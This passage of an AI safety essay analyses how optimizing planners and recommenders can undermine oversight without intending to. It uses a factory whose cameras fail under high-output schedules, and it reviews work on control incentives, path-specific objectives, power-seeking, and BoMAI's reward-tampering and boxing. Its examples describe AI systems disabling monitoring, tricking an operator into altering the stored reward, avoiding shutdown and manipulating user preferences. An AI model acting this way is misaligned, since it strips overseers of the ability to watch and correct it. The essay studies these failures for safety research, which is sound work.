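The graphical criterion is correspondingly weaker. A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and a utility node are both downstream of the decision, and no path has to connect W to utility. In Carey's example, a recommender system that does not intend to change its users' preferences still changes them if the most persuasive videos are also the ones that users would click on anyway.

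To apply this to the factory, an engineer has to add the cameras to the diagram, since the planner's model doesn't contain them. Suppose the baseline is a slow schedule that keeps the cameras on, the distance is 1 if the cameras' state differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise, and c is 0.5. If every top-scoring schedule needs overdrive and overdrive trips the supply, there is an impact incentive on the cameras but no instrumental control incentive. The loose cable creates neither incentive, since right-press schedules score just as well.

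The definition separates these two cases, but the graphical criterion does not. Almost anything a schedule can physically affect is downstream of the decision, so the diagram admits an impact incentive on the cable as well as on the camera supply. To tell which effects are selected, the engineer needs facts about the wiring and the schedules that score well.

A designer might respond by adding the cameras to the model and penalizing any change to them. Carey notes that such a penalty, called an impact measure, creates an instrumental control incentive on the protected variable, because the agent now gains by keeping that variable near its baseline. This incentive is sometimes desirable, such as when a recommender should protect its users from extremist content that other people post. In the factory, however, the penalty could give the planner a reason to prevent supervisors from switching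 off a camera for repairs.

### Whether oversight withstands actions not aimed at it

Even if the planner isn't aiming at the cameras, harm to them is rare only if they seldom fail by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats this condition as separate from the question of incentives. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is both "subtle", meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and "manipulable", meaning that deliberate action can easily do harm through it. They propose removing the agent's incentive to control anything delicate. A person's political beliefs may be delicate. So may the mechanism that computes an agent's reward, since an agent that tampered with it might also remove the penalty for tampering.

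Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare something manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots, but not if they fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet.

They draw a parallel to the distinction between safety and security in computing. A program that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work is safer, because they are unlikely to type that by accident, but it is no more secure against someone who wants to do damage. Requiring a secret password would improve both. Step 5 requires only safety. The cameras have to keep running during ordinary operation, but they don't have to withstand a saboteur who knows about the shared circuit. Safety is usually easier to provide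 than security, which makes the argument more plausible.

### An objective that ignores one path

Farquhar and colleagues show how to remove the incentive when the delicate variable is already in the model. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z(ā) the value that the delicate variable would take under the default. The path-specific objective scores the action as

U(a, Z(ā)).

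The action has its normal effects on everything except Z, which the calculation holds at its default value. No path leads from the action to Z in the modified diagram, so by the graphical criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on Z.

In their first demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent does this. An agent with the path-specific objective scores every action as if the person stayed on the path, so barging gains it nothing and it takes the long way. If the designers' real values include a penalty of 11 for barging, the ordinary agent's outcome is worth −1 and the other agent's is still worth 1, although neither objective includes the penalty.

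The path-specific agent still responds to the person's actual position. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving the agent a 10% chance of a random action at each step, so that it sometimes barged by accident and then used the short path. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, but it could be a drawback for oversight. A factory planner built this way wouldn't darken the screens, but if a blown fuse darkened them and the model registered it, the planner could schedule risky runs while nobody was watching.

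Leaving the cameras out of a hand-written model has a similar effect to a path-specific objective. The factory model predicts output as if no supervisor ever halted a run, which holds the supervisors' behavior fixed. This omission also removes the incentive without requiring anyone to model the supervisors. A path-specific objective requires a causal diagram and at least partial observation of the delicate variable. It usually also requires a simulation, because experiments alone can't identify most of the effects involved over several time steps.

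### A recommender without the incentive

The second demonstration tests what happens when the incentive is gone but the variable isn't stable. Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated recommender system that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and a recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become slightly more interested in the topics they see. A population of neural networks learns to make the recommendations over 2,000 steps, and every ten steps the training procedure replaces the worst networks with copies of the best.

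Ordinary training in this setting favors recommenders that attract predictable users and make their preferences even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since they consider it fine to build loyalty through good service. They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy so that it no longer rewarded a network for changing its users' preferences. They tried three defaults for those preferences: the users' original preferences, the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and a simple rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favorite topic at every step.

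Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced preference drift compared with ordinary training. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. Compared with ordinary training, the recommenders were about as accurate, users' loyalty changed at about the same rate, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time.

However, preferences still drifted. Users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations caused some drift. The rest depends on accuracy, because a more accurate recommender shows users the same favorite topics more often, which makes their preferences shift faster. The earlier remedy of moving recommenders between environments at every step shows the same pattern. It slowed learning and kept drift low at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and led to more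 drift.

Training selects part of the drift through its correlation with accuracy. It favors accurate recommenders, and accuracy shifts preferences, even when the score gives no credit for the shift. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge this limit in their theory, writing that a policy without the incentive "may still systematically affect" the delicate variable as a side effect of pursuing something else. The experiment is a simulation whose designers built in the tendency of preferences to follow exposure, so it is not evidence of how fragile real preferences are, let alone real cameras. It does show that optimization can push a variable in a consistent direction even when the score excludes that variable by construction.

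### Random actions and optimized ones

Farquhar and colleagues call stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree". An action that can damage something deliberately can also damage it when taken for another reason, so nothing that can be manipulated is stable under every possible behavior. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for systems that can be isolated, such as the implementation of a reward function, or that already withstand competitive pressure, such as political preferences.

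A chess program fits this description well, since no move on the board affects the power supply. The factory cameras would fit it if they had their own circuit and nothing else connected them to the machines. Because they share a circuit, whether they fit depends on which actions we use to judge them. In the earlier statistical model, the cameras look stable under random schedules. If score and strain are strongly correlated, the cameras look much less stable under the best of 10,000 schedules, although that schedule isn't aimed at them either.

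The puzzle box has the same ambiguity. Someone who isn't trying to open it might fumble with it, applying weak forces in all directions, or use it as a mallet to drive a nail, applying strong forces in one direction. Surviving the fumbling is poor evidence that the box will survive the hammering. A planner's search resembles the hammering, because it pushes hard toward high output and puts whatever strain on the cameras that requires. Step 5 therefore has to hold for the schedules that the planner actually produces.

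Farquhar and colleagues describe how this kind of instability could arise for a recommender. The content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, might also happen to radicalize them. They connect the problem to an objection by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who argue that an agent may systematically influence a variable that shares information with its utility even when it has no incentive to do so.

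## Shared causes and scarce resources

The state of the cameras shares information with a schedule's score because both depend on how much power the machines draw. The first argument for systematic selection generalizes from cases like this one. It has three premises:

1. High-scoring plans use more of some physical input than plans in general do.
2. Oversight depends on the same input.
3. The supply is limited, so a plan that uses a lot of the input can leave too little for oversight.

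If all three premises hold, high-scoring plans disturb oversight more often than plans in general, even if the planner never chooses a plan in order to disturb it. But each premise is a claim about a physical setting and can be false.

### Following the power draw

In the earlier statistical model, a single correlation r between score and strain determined how often the best of 10,000 schedules trips the cameras. If power draw is the only link between score and strain, and both relationships are linear, then

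r = a × b,

where a is the correlation between score and power draw, and b is the correlation between power draw and strain. For example, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 give r = 0.3, the case in which the chosen schedule trips the cameras 2.7% of the time. Its score is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so its power draw is 0.6 × 3.85 = 2.31 above on average, and its strain is 0.5 × 2.31 = 1.16 above.

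Now suppose an engineer moves the cameras to their own circuit. The planner's schedules stay the same, so a is still 0.6, but b and r fall to zero because the whole correlation came from one shared wire that the planner never represented. The machines had accounted for b², or 25%, of the variance in strain, and the rest came from other causes such as heat and aging parts. Even if the average strain stayed the same, losing the machines' share of the variance would cut the failure rate to about 0.03%, both for a random schedule and for the best of 10,000.

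The first premise fails if the schedules with the highest output also use less power. For example, a schedule that groups similar jobs might spend less time reheating a furnace, and so make more units with less power. In that case a is negative, and a search for high output protects the cameras. The third premise fails if the circuit has capacity to spare even when every machine runs at full speed.

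The second premise is easier to make false for some inputs than for others. Electricity is easy to separate with a second circuit. But oversight also uses supervisors' attention, which is harder to separate because a faster schedule gives them more events to check per hour.

### Influence without an incentive

Changing a planner's objective may leave in place a correlation that changing its wiring would break. Carey and colleagues proposed to stop a recommender from manipulating its users' opinions by having it choose posts based on a prediction of what users would click on if they still had their original opinions. Like a path-specific objective, this removes the incentive to change opinions.

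In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) test this remedy on a mobile game that sells items to players. The game uses a manipulative technique taken from a patent. It matches a new player against a more skilled one who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item caused the loss, and buys it.

Let R₀ be the player's ranking of the items before the match and R the ranking afterward. The remedy is to choose opponents by what the player would buy if R were replaced with R₀, "everything else being equal". Armstrong and Gorman point out that this phrase has no definite meaning until someone lists what else the match can change. They add one such variable, the player's knowledge of how to play (K).

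In their first case, the skilled opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, so K is the same for both, but the expensive sword also leads the player to overrate it. Once the AI substitutes R₀ for R, it predicts that the player will value the two swords equally and buy the cheaper one. The remedy works here because the AI gains nothing from an opponent with the expensive sword.

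In their second case, the expensive item is a mace, which is as good as the longsword but handles differently. A player who loses to a mace both overrates maces and starts learning to use one. R and K now always change together. If the longsword costs $5 and the mace $20, the AI's records contain only the first two rows of this table, but the remedy requires a prediction for the third:

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge K | Ranking | Purchase |
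|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Weapons equal | $5 |
| Mace | Maces | Mace better | $20 |
| Mace | Maces | Weapons equal | Never observed |

Two rules fit the records perfectly. The first is that players spend $20 when they rank the mace higher. If the AI learns this rule, it predicts $5 for the third row and the remedy works. The second is that players spend $20 when they have learned to use maces. If the AI learns this one, it predicts $20 and keeps sending opponents with maces. Replacing R with R₀ doesn't change that prediction, because the second rule doesn't use R.

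More data may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Gorman note that an AI with enough records could find a few players who learned about maces without changing their ranking, but these players would be unusual. If one were an artist who bought the mace for its looks, the AI would base its treatment of every player on the artist's behavior. In general, they expect the remedy to weaken the correlation between manipulative matches and high predicted sales, but not remove it.

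Carey and colleagues also warn in the incentives paper that the lack of an incentive is practically meaningful only if no variables act as "proxies" for one another. One co-author replied to Armstrong and Gorman's post, agreeing that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. The paper's next version renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make the distinction clear. The rejoinder to the co-author's reply was that the danger is greater than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

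The remedy does remove some manipulation. A comment under the post describes a recommender that queues five posts and shows each one only after the user clicks the one before. Users click a cat post half the time. They click a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks the rest. Five panda posts therefore get an average of 2 clicks, and five cat posts get 0.97. A recommender that predicts clicks from users' original opinions predicts only 0.66 for the panda posts, so it shows cats. It no longer accepts a lower chance of a first click in order to create enthusiasts.

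Whether the mace case resembles the factory depends on why players buy maces. If they buy them because they have learned to use them, they would have done so without the inflated ranking, and the change in ranking is selected by correlation, as the camera failures are. If they buy them because they overrate them, K is only a proxy for R in the AI's predictions, and the manipulation causes the sales even though the designers rewrote the objective to ignore it. The second possibility requires a model fitted to records of real purchases, so only the first applies to a factory planner with a hand-written model.

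### Shared information has no direction

Farquhar and colleagues suggest studying such cases through the mutual information between the delicate variable and the utility, or as "incentivized side-effects", which they leave to future work. Mutual information measures how far learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two jointly normal variables with correlation r, it is

−½ log₂(1 − r²) bits.

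Correlations of 0.3 and −0.3 between score and strain both give only about 0.07 bits of mutual information. In the earlier model, however, the positive correlation made camera failures much more likely, and the negative one made them much rarer.

So mutual information can show that a search for high scores will probably shift a variable, but not in which direction. To conclude that the shift is harmful, we also need a reason to expect a shift in the harmful direction. Scarcity is one possible reason, since power that the machines use is unavailable to the cameras.

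### Variables pushed to extreme values

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has claimed more generally that a system optimizing a function of n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. For example, an AI told only to drive someone to the airport as fast as possible has no reason to limit its speed or acceleration.

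Armstrong has examined when this claim holds. In ordinary circumstances, the things people leave unstated tend to either change along with the stated goal or stay roughly constant. For example, a beating heart usually goes with good health, and human drivers rarely kill their passengers on the way to the airport. These patterns become less reliable as the optimization gets more extreme and the setting less familiar.

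He also asks whether an AI with a modest goal would leave other variables alone. In his example, an AI could make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, 10,000 by dominating the industry or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world. If it maximizes the number of widgets, the last option is the most attractive. A target of exactly 15 seems to remove the attraction. But suppose production v varies at random and the AI maximizes the expected value of −(v − 15)². For any target T,

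E[−(v − T)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − T)².

The first term rewards making v as predictable as possible, and the second rewards hitting the target on average. Making v almost perfectly predictable may require unusual control over suppliers, machines and people who might interfere.

Both effects can appear in the factory. Suppose the managers ask for 420 units a day, and the planner picks at random among schedules with that predicted output. With r = 0.3, the chance of a camera failure is about 0.2%, compared with 2.7% for the highest-scoring schedule. Now suppose the model includes random breakdowns and the planner uses the squared objective. A schedule that averages 420 units with a standard deviation of 10 scores −100. One that runs spare machines in parallel averages 422 with a standard deviation of 3 and scores −9 − 4 = −13. The planner chooses the second, whose spare machines draw extra power.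 A modest target therefore weakens the first premise of the shared-cause argument only if keeping output steady doesn't consume the shared input.

### Two theorems about neglected attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of Russell's claim. In its setup, a state of the world has L attributes that people value. A state s is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more of a shared budget. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. People's utility U is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.

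A robot changes the state gradually, passing only through feasible states. It pursues a proxy objective that is continuous and strictly increasing but depends on only some of the attributes. The robot eventually raises the proxy to its highest attainable value, or without limit if no such value exists.

Theorem 1 states that if this process converges to a state s*, every attribute k that the proxy leaves out ends at its minimum, bₖ. If one of these attributes ended above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. The resulting state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the robot would not have stopped at s*.

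This alone doesn't show that people lose anything. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which they can lose without limit, which is that for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The theorem states that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every neglected attribute k, there is a number B such that optimization eventually brings utility down to u or lower whenever bₖ is below B.

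A two-attribute example shows why the condition matters. Suppose x + y can be at most 10, the proxy counts only x, and y can fall as low as −5. The robot ends at x = 15 and y = −5. If people's utility is x + y, this outcome still gives the maximum of 10, because each unit of y lost allows a gain of one unit of x, which people value equally. The condition fails here, since the states with a total between u and 10 extend without limit in both directions. If utility is instead −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, a severe shortage of either attribute is very bad. Utility is about −0.01 when both attributes are 5, but about −148 at the robot's endpoint, and it falls without limit as the lower bound on y falls.

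### A budget shared by four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommender. Its designers' utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and diversity and well-being at 6. The squares add up to 80, so some of the budget is unused, and the utility is 16. The best attainable state has every attribute at 5, for a utility of 20. A robot that treats each pair of attributes evenly can pass through this state on its way up, but the proxy is only 10 there, so it continues until diversity and well-being reach zero and the other two reach √50, or about 7.07. The proxy and the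 utility are then both about 14.1, so the utility is lower than at the start.

The lower bound of zero matters because a square increases with an attribute only when the attribute is zero or above. Below zero, lowering a neglected attribute further would use budget, and the argument behind Theorem 1 would no longer work. The bound also limits the loss, so the example doesn't show the unlimited losses of Theorem 2.

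One remedy is to hold the neglected attributes fixed. If diversity and well-being stay at 6, revenue and engagement can each rise to 3.74, and utility rises from 16 to 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in utility. They also acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

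Another remedy is for people to watch the state and replace the proxy at regular intervals. In the example, they could start with a proxy of revenue and engagement and change it once all four attributes reached 5. This guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy. This last condition is a particular problem when the neglected attribute is oversight itself, because people would be using the cameras to see when to intervene.

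### Trades that the model cannot represent

In both theorems, the objective omits some attributes, but the robot can still choose to lower them in exchange for more of what the objective rewards. A planner whose world model has no variable for the cameras can't consider giving them less power. The theorems therefore apply to such a planner only if carrying out its plans forces that trade in reality.

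Suppose the shared circuit can supply 100 kilowatts and the cameras need 10. An engineer who doesn't know about the cameras might copy the 100 from the circuit's label into the model as the machines' limit. If more power always means more output, the best schedule uses all 100, and the cameras lose power. Another engineer might reserve power for "other equipment" and enter 90. The best schedule then uses 90, and the cameras keep running however long the planner searches.

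Theorem 1 would predict that the neglected cameras end up with no power in both cases. That prediction fails in the second case because the planner cannot move the last 10 kilowatts from the cameras to the machines. If the model included the cameras' power but the objective ignored it, the planner would cut that power to zero to free 10 kilowatts for production. Leaving the cameras out of both the model and the objective can therefore protect them, provided someone has set aside their share of the power budget.

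Physical details also determine which equipment loses power when a plan requires too much of it. The cameras might have a battery, or a relay that gives them priority over the machines. A machine would then stop, and the factory would make fewer units than the model predicted, but the supervisors could still see through the cameras.

The theorems also assume that every attribute draws on the same limited resources. The camera cable that the left press shakes loose uses nothing that production needs, and repairing it wouldn't change the machines' output. Scarcity therefore gives no reason to expect the planner to favor the left press.

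### Resource use and power-seeking

The claim that search favors plans that gather resources is different from the claim that it favors plans that disable monitoring. A planner's model often represents resources. In the factory model, the schedule determines power draw, which determines output, so the planner can use extra power to get a higher score. Heavy power use is then an intended effect.

Some theorems about power-seeking apply to resources that the planner represents. The instrumental convergence hypothesis is that gaining power and resources is the best way to achieve most objectives. Turner (2022) formalizes this hypothesis in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* for Markov decision processes, which specify states, actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards. He proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that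 seeks power by keeping the agent's options open and avoiding deactivation.

Suppose the factory planner must decide in the morning whether to reserve extra electricity. If it does, it can run any one of three production programs later in the day; otherwise, it can run only a fourth. Each objective ranks the four programs by value, with no ties. Of the 24 possible rankings, 6 put the fourth program first. The other 18, or 75%, make it optimal to reserve the electricity. If the reserve allowed nine programs instead of three, the share would be 90%.

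Turner's results also cover many decision procedures that aren't optimal, provided that changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect their choices. This matters for practical planners, which discard most plans without checking them. He also shows that the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake.

But we learn little about one known objective by counting possible ones. The factory's managers want the most units, and an engineer can check whether the schedule with the highest predicted output needs the reserve. The 75% would be the probability of reserving electricity only if all 24 rankings were equally likely, and people don't choose objectives at random. The figure also depends on how the model divides outcomes. If it treated the three programs as one outcome, there would be only two rankings, and the share would fall to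 50%.

Even if these theorems apply to resources, they don't apply to a monitor that is absent from the model. Turner argues that an AI smarter than any human would anticipate people's attempts to shut it down and prepare for them, since plans that avoid shutdown score higher under most objectives. His argument applies only if the AI considers shutdown as a possible outcome. The factory model doesn't distinguish a day with dark screens from an otherwise identical day with working cameras, so counting the objectives that favor each can't reveal a preference for either.

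The theorems can still support the first premise of the shared-cause argument, because they give a reason to expect planners with many different objectives to seek more electricity. Whether a planner's extra electricity use makes the supervisors lose their view depends on which circuit the cameras are on.

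## How a model with no variable for oversight can still favor its failure

The shared-cause argument applies to any planner whose plans compete with oversight for the same supply, whether people wrote its world model or fitted it to data. A second argument for systematic selection applies only to fitted models and doesn't depend on scarcity. A fitted model estimates a plan's results from the past results of similar plans. Those past results depended on everything that happened after each plan started, including whether anyone was watching. If some plans did well partly because they disabled monitoring, the model's estimates include that advantage, even though it has no variable for monitoring.

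### Two plans for one job

Suppose the factory can run a job in two ways. The slow plan always makes 70 units. The fast plan makes 100 units, or none if a supervisor stops it. The fast plan shuts off the cameras in 80% of runs. Supervisors stop 40% of the fast runs they can see, but they can't stop a run they don't see, and they never stop the slow plan.

In a typical 100 fast runs, the cameras fail in 80, and all of those finish. Supervisors watch the other 20 and stop 8. The remaining 92 runs make 100 units each, so the average is 92. More generally, if f is the probability that the cameras fail, the fast plan averages

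100f + 60(1 − f) = 60 + 40f.

A model fitted to these records predicts 92 units for the fast plan, so the planner chooses it over the slow plan. If the cameras had always worked, the fast plan's average would have been 60, and the planner would have chosen the slow plan. The choice changes at f = 0.25, so the fast plan wins only because the cameras fail in more than a quarter of its runs.

A hand-written model based on the machines' data sheets leaves out stops. It predicts 100 units for the fast plan and 70 for the other, so the planner chooses the fast plan however reliable the cameras are.

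| World model | Slow plan | Fast plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, ignoring stops | 70 | 100 | Fast |
| Fitted, cameras failing in 80% of fast runs | 70 | 92 | Fast |
| Fitted, cameras always on | 70 | 60 | Slow |

A random choice between the two plans would darken the screens 40% of the time. Planning with either the hand-written model or the model fitted to the actual records raises this to 80%, so the Price equation gives the same shift for each. With the hand-written model, the failures are selected by correlation, as in the earlier shared-circuit example. With the fitted model, they are selected by contribution, because past failures raised the output from which the planner computed the fast plan's score. The planner doesn't intend the failures in either case.

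The fitted model correctly estimates that the fast plan averages 92 units, which the hand-written model overestimates. Better data or a randomized trial of the two plans would only confirm that average. The absorbed advantage is therefore a different problem from planners exploiting inaccurate models.

### What happens to the accidental argument

The argument that unmodeled effects are accidental relied on ties, such as the tie between two presses when only one shook a camera cable loose. A fitted model can break such a tie, because runs on the press that loosened the cable have a different record.

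The model can even favor the worse press. Suppose the job's fast plan can run on either press. The right press gives the figures above. The left press makes only 90 units. It draws too little power to trip the camera supply, but it always shakes the cable loose, so nobody ever stops it. An engineer then moves the cameras to their own circuit, and the factory refits the model to new records.

| Plan | Hand-written model | Fitted, before the repair | Fitted, after the repair |
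|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast, right press | 100 | 92 | 60 |
| Fast, left press | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The planner stays on the right press with the hand-written model, and the repair holds. With the fitted model, it switches to the left press, and the supervisors lose their view again. The planner only moved to the plan with the next best record, though an observer might conclude that it was looking for another way to darken the screens. That plan had a good record because it also prevented stops.

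The fourth step of the accidental argument is that the planner never chooses a plan for the sake of an effect it doesn't represent. This is true if "for the sake of" refers to the planner's reasons. But if it means "selection for" in Sober's sense, the step is false for a fitted model, because the oversight failures helped cause the plan's high rank.

This argument requires records from runs that people supervised, because a model fitted to a simulator without supervisors would resemble the hand-written one. The records must also include the stopped runs. If a clerk deletes them as incomplete, the fast plan averages 100 units, and the failures no longer contribute to its score. Finally, the model must distinguish plans that disable monitoring from those that don't. If the records didn't show which press ran each job, the fitted model couldn't favor the left one.

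Finally, losing oversight must improve the recorded result. Supervisors often help a run rather than stop it, for example by clearing a jam before it ruins a batch. Suppose fast runs average 90 units when supervisors can see and 50 when they can't. If the cameras fail in 80% of fast runs, the fast plan averages 58, and the planner chooses the slow plan. The model's estimates again include the effect of the cameras, but this time the search favors the plan that protects them.

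### An incentive that the planner's diagram leaves out

In a causal diagram of the real factory, a path runs from the plan through the cameras to output, so an instrumental control incentive is possible. It is present because the fast plan gains 32 units of average output through its effect on the cameras. If the fast plan ran but the cameras stayed on, as they would under the slow plan, average output would fall from 92 to 60.

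The planner's own diagram has a single arrow from plan to output. This diagram is also correct, because the fitted model has averaged over the missing variable:

P(output | plan) = Σ P(cameras | plan) · P(output | plan, cameras),

where the sum runs over the two states of the cameras. Only the left side appears in the model. A reviewer who inspected the planner's diagram would find no incentive to control the cameras, since it contains no cameras. The 32 units are still in the score.

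### A boxed agent

Conversely, a learned model can introduce an incentive that the real diagram lacks. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) design an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) to avoid this. They worry that an agent rewarded for completing tasks could earn more reward by taking control of its own reward and neutralizing anyone able to interfere.

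BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator types replies along with a reward between 0 and 1. It works in episodes with a time limit and chooses actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. If someone presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for every remaining step. Until then, no information can leave the room. BoMAI can influence the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power outside can't increase them.

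But BoMAI has to learn a world model. It starts with a very large set of candidate programs that predict observations and rewards, updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and plans each episode with the most probable one. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, which become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if the true environment and the mentor's policy are among its candidates. They acknowledge that meeting this condition makes the algorithm far too computationally intensive to run.

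One of BoMAI's candidate models predicts the reward the operator gives, and another predicts the number eventually stored in the computer's memory. The two are equally accurate as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But suppose BoMAI could print a message that would trick the operator into starting a process after leaving the room, and that this process would change the stored number to 1. Suppose also that the operator would give 0.6 for an honest answer and 0.1 for the trick. The first model predicts those rewards, so it favors honesty. The second predicts 0.6 for honesty and 1 for the trick, so it favors the trick. BoMAI can't distinguish the two models from experience until it tries the trick.

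Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, a causal influence diagram with "nice" properties doesn't guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves "nicely". For BoMAI, the designers' diagram of the room is safe, but the model BoMAI learns may not be. In the factory, the planner's diagram looks safe, but the real one isn't. Someone checking either system has to compare the system's own model with a diagram of its real situation.

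### What a reward prediction is a prediction of

To decide which learned models are safe, Cohen and colleagues need to say what a model's reward output refers to. They can't just look for the operator or the memory cell inside the model, because it may contain no representation of the world's state that a person would recognize, as they explain in a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021).

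What a world model "models" is defined by its predictions. A real-world feature is a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world. It can be undefined for some states, but it must take a value at least once between any two consecutive actions. A world model models the feature if, for every possible sequence of actions and at every step, the rewards it predicts have exactly the same probability distribution as the feature would have in reality.

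Maximizing reward inside the model is therefore the same as maximizing the feature in the real world, whether or not anyone chose the feature or knows it exists. In the tampering example, the designers wanted BoMAI to maximize the operator's approval, but planning with the second model would maximize the number in a memory cell.

A model is "benign" if it models some feature that doesn't depend on outside events caused by BoMAI's actions in the current episode. The operator's typed reward meets this condition because the operator gives it before anything in the room can affect the outside. The final contents of the memory don't meet it, because they can depend on what the operator does after leaving the room.

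We can adapt these definitions to the factory by dividing output by 100 and calling a model benign if it models a feature that doesn't depend on camera failures caused by the plan. The hand-written model predicts 1 for the fast plan and 0.7 for the slow one. These are the machines' programmed production targets, which don't depend on the cameras, so the model is benign. A fitted model that predicts 1 in 92% of fast runs and 0 in the other 8% models actual output, which depends on whether the cameras fail, so it isn't benign. Its users asked for output and got it, but they never specified whether output gained by blinding the supervisors should count.

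Yet both planners choose the fast plan, and the cameras fail equally often under both. A benign model removes the reward for disabling oversight, but speed and camera failure remain correlated.

### Penalizing memory

Cohen and colleagues try to make BoMAI settle on a benign model by penalizing memory. Each candidate program has two working tapes, one with ℓ cells and one of unlimited length. It can use the unlimited tape only between episodes, and it must output an episode's rewards before that episode ends. Its prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ times another factor that depends on the program, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, 20 extra cells make a program 10²⁰ times less probable at the start, other things being equal.

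A program that predicts only the rewards the operator types can leave the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterward on the unlimited tape. A program whose rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving the room must compute those events before it outputs the rewards, so it has to fit them on the limited tape along with the events in the room.

The safety proof turns this idea into the Space Requirements Assumption. Let μ be a perfectly accurate model. A model is ε-accurate if its predictions of everything that follows, given how BoMAI actually behaves, differ from the truth by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event). The assumption is that, for small enough ε, every ε-accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than μ. The proof then has three steps:

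1. From some episode onward, BoMAI always plans with an ε-accurate model.
2. If β is small enough, then with probability close to 1, BoMAI eventually stops planning with models that use more memory than μ.
3. By the assumption, any ε-accurate model that uses no more memory than μ is benign.

Under the resulting Eventual Benignity theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually switches permanently to benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes this takes. For the period before the switch, Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments. One is that BoMAI will learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world.

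The 2021 version includes a preliminary test of whether larger environments need models with more memory. For each of ten tasks from a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest neural network that scored above the median, measuring size by the widest layer. The widths ranged from 8 for a pendulum described by three numbers to 1,600 for a walking robot described by 24. But another walking task, also described by 24 numbers, needed a width of only 400, so something besides the size of the environment affects memory use. The assumption also concerns a narrower comparison, between modeling a room and modeling the same room plus its surroundings. The researchers found no existing data on that comparison and don't claim to have settled the question.

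In the factory, the assumption is false. Actual output depends on the cameras, so the perfectly accurate model μ isn't benign, and the assumption would require it to use more memory than itself. A memory penalty wouldn't help, since storing an average of 92 takes no more space than storing 60. BoMAI's physical isolation prevents this problem. Because nothing outside can affect an episode's rewards, there is no real advantage for an accurate model to represent, and the penalty only has to exclude false hypotheses that happen to fit the data.

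### The forum exchange

Before publication, Cohen invited criticism of the proof in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), and offered prizes for the best comments. The proof then relied on a penalty for computing time. Its second assumption, the Useless Computation Assumption, was roughly that a model which simulates the outside world too early does some work that doesn't improve its predictions. Cohen and colleagues had replaced this with the Space Requirements Assumption by February 2020, so the objections below address the older version.

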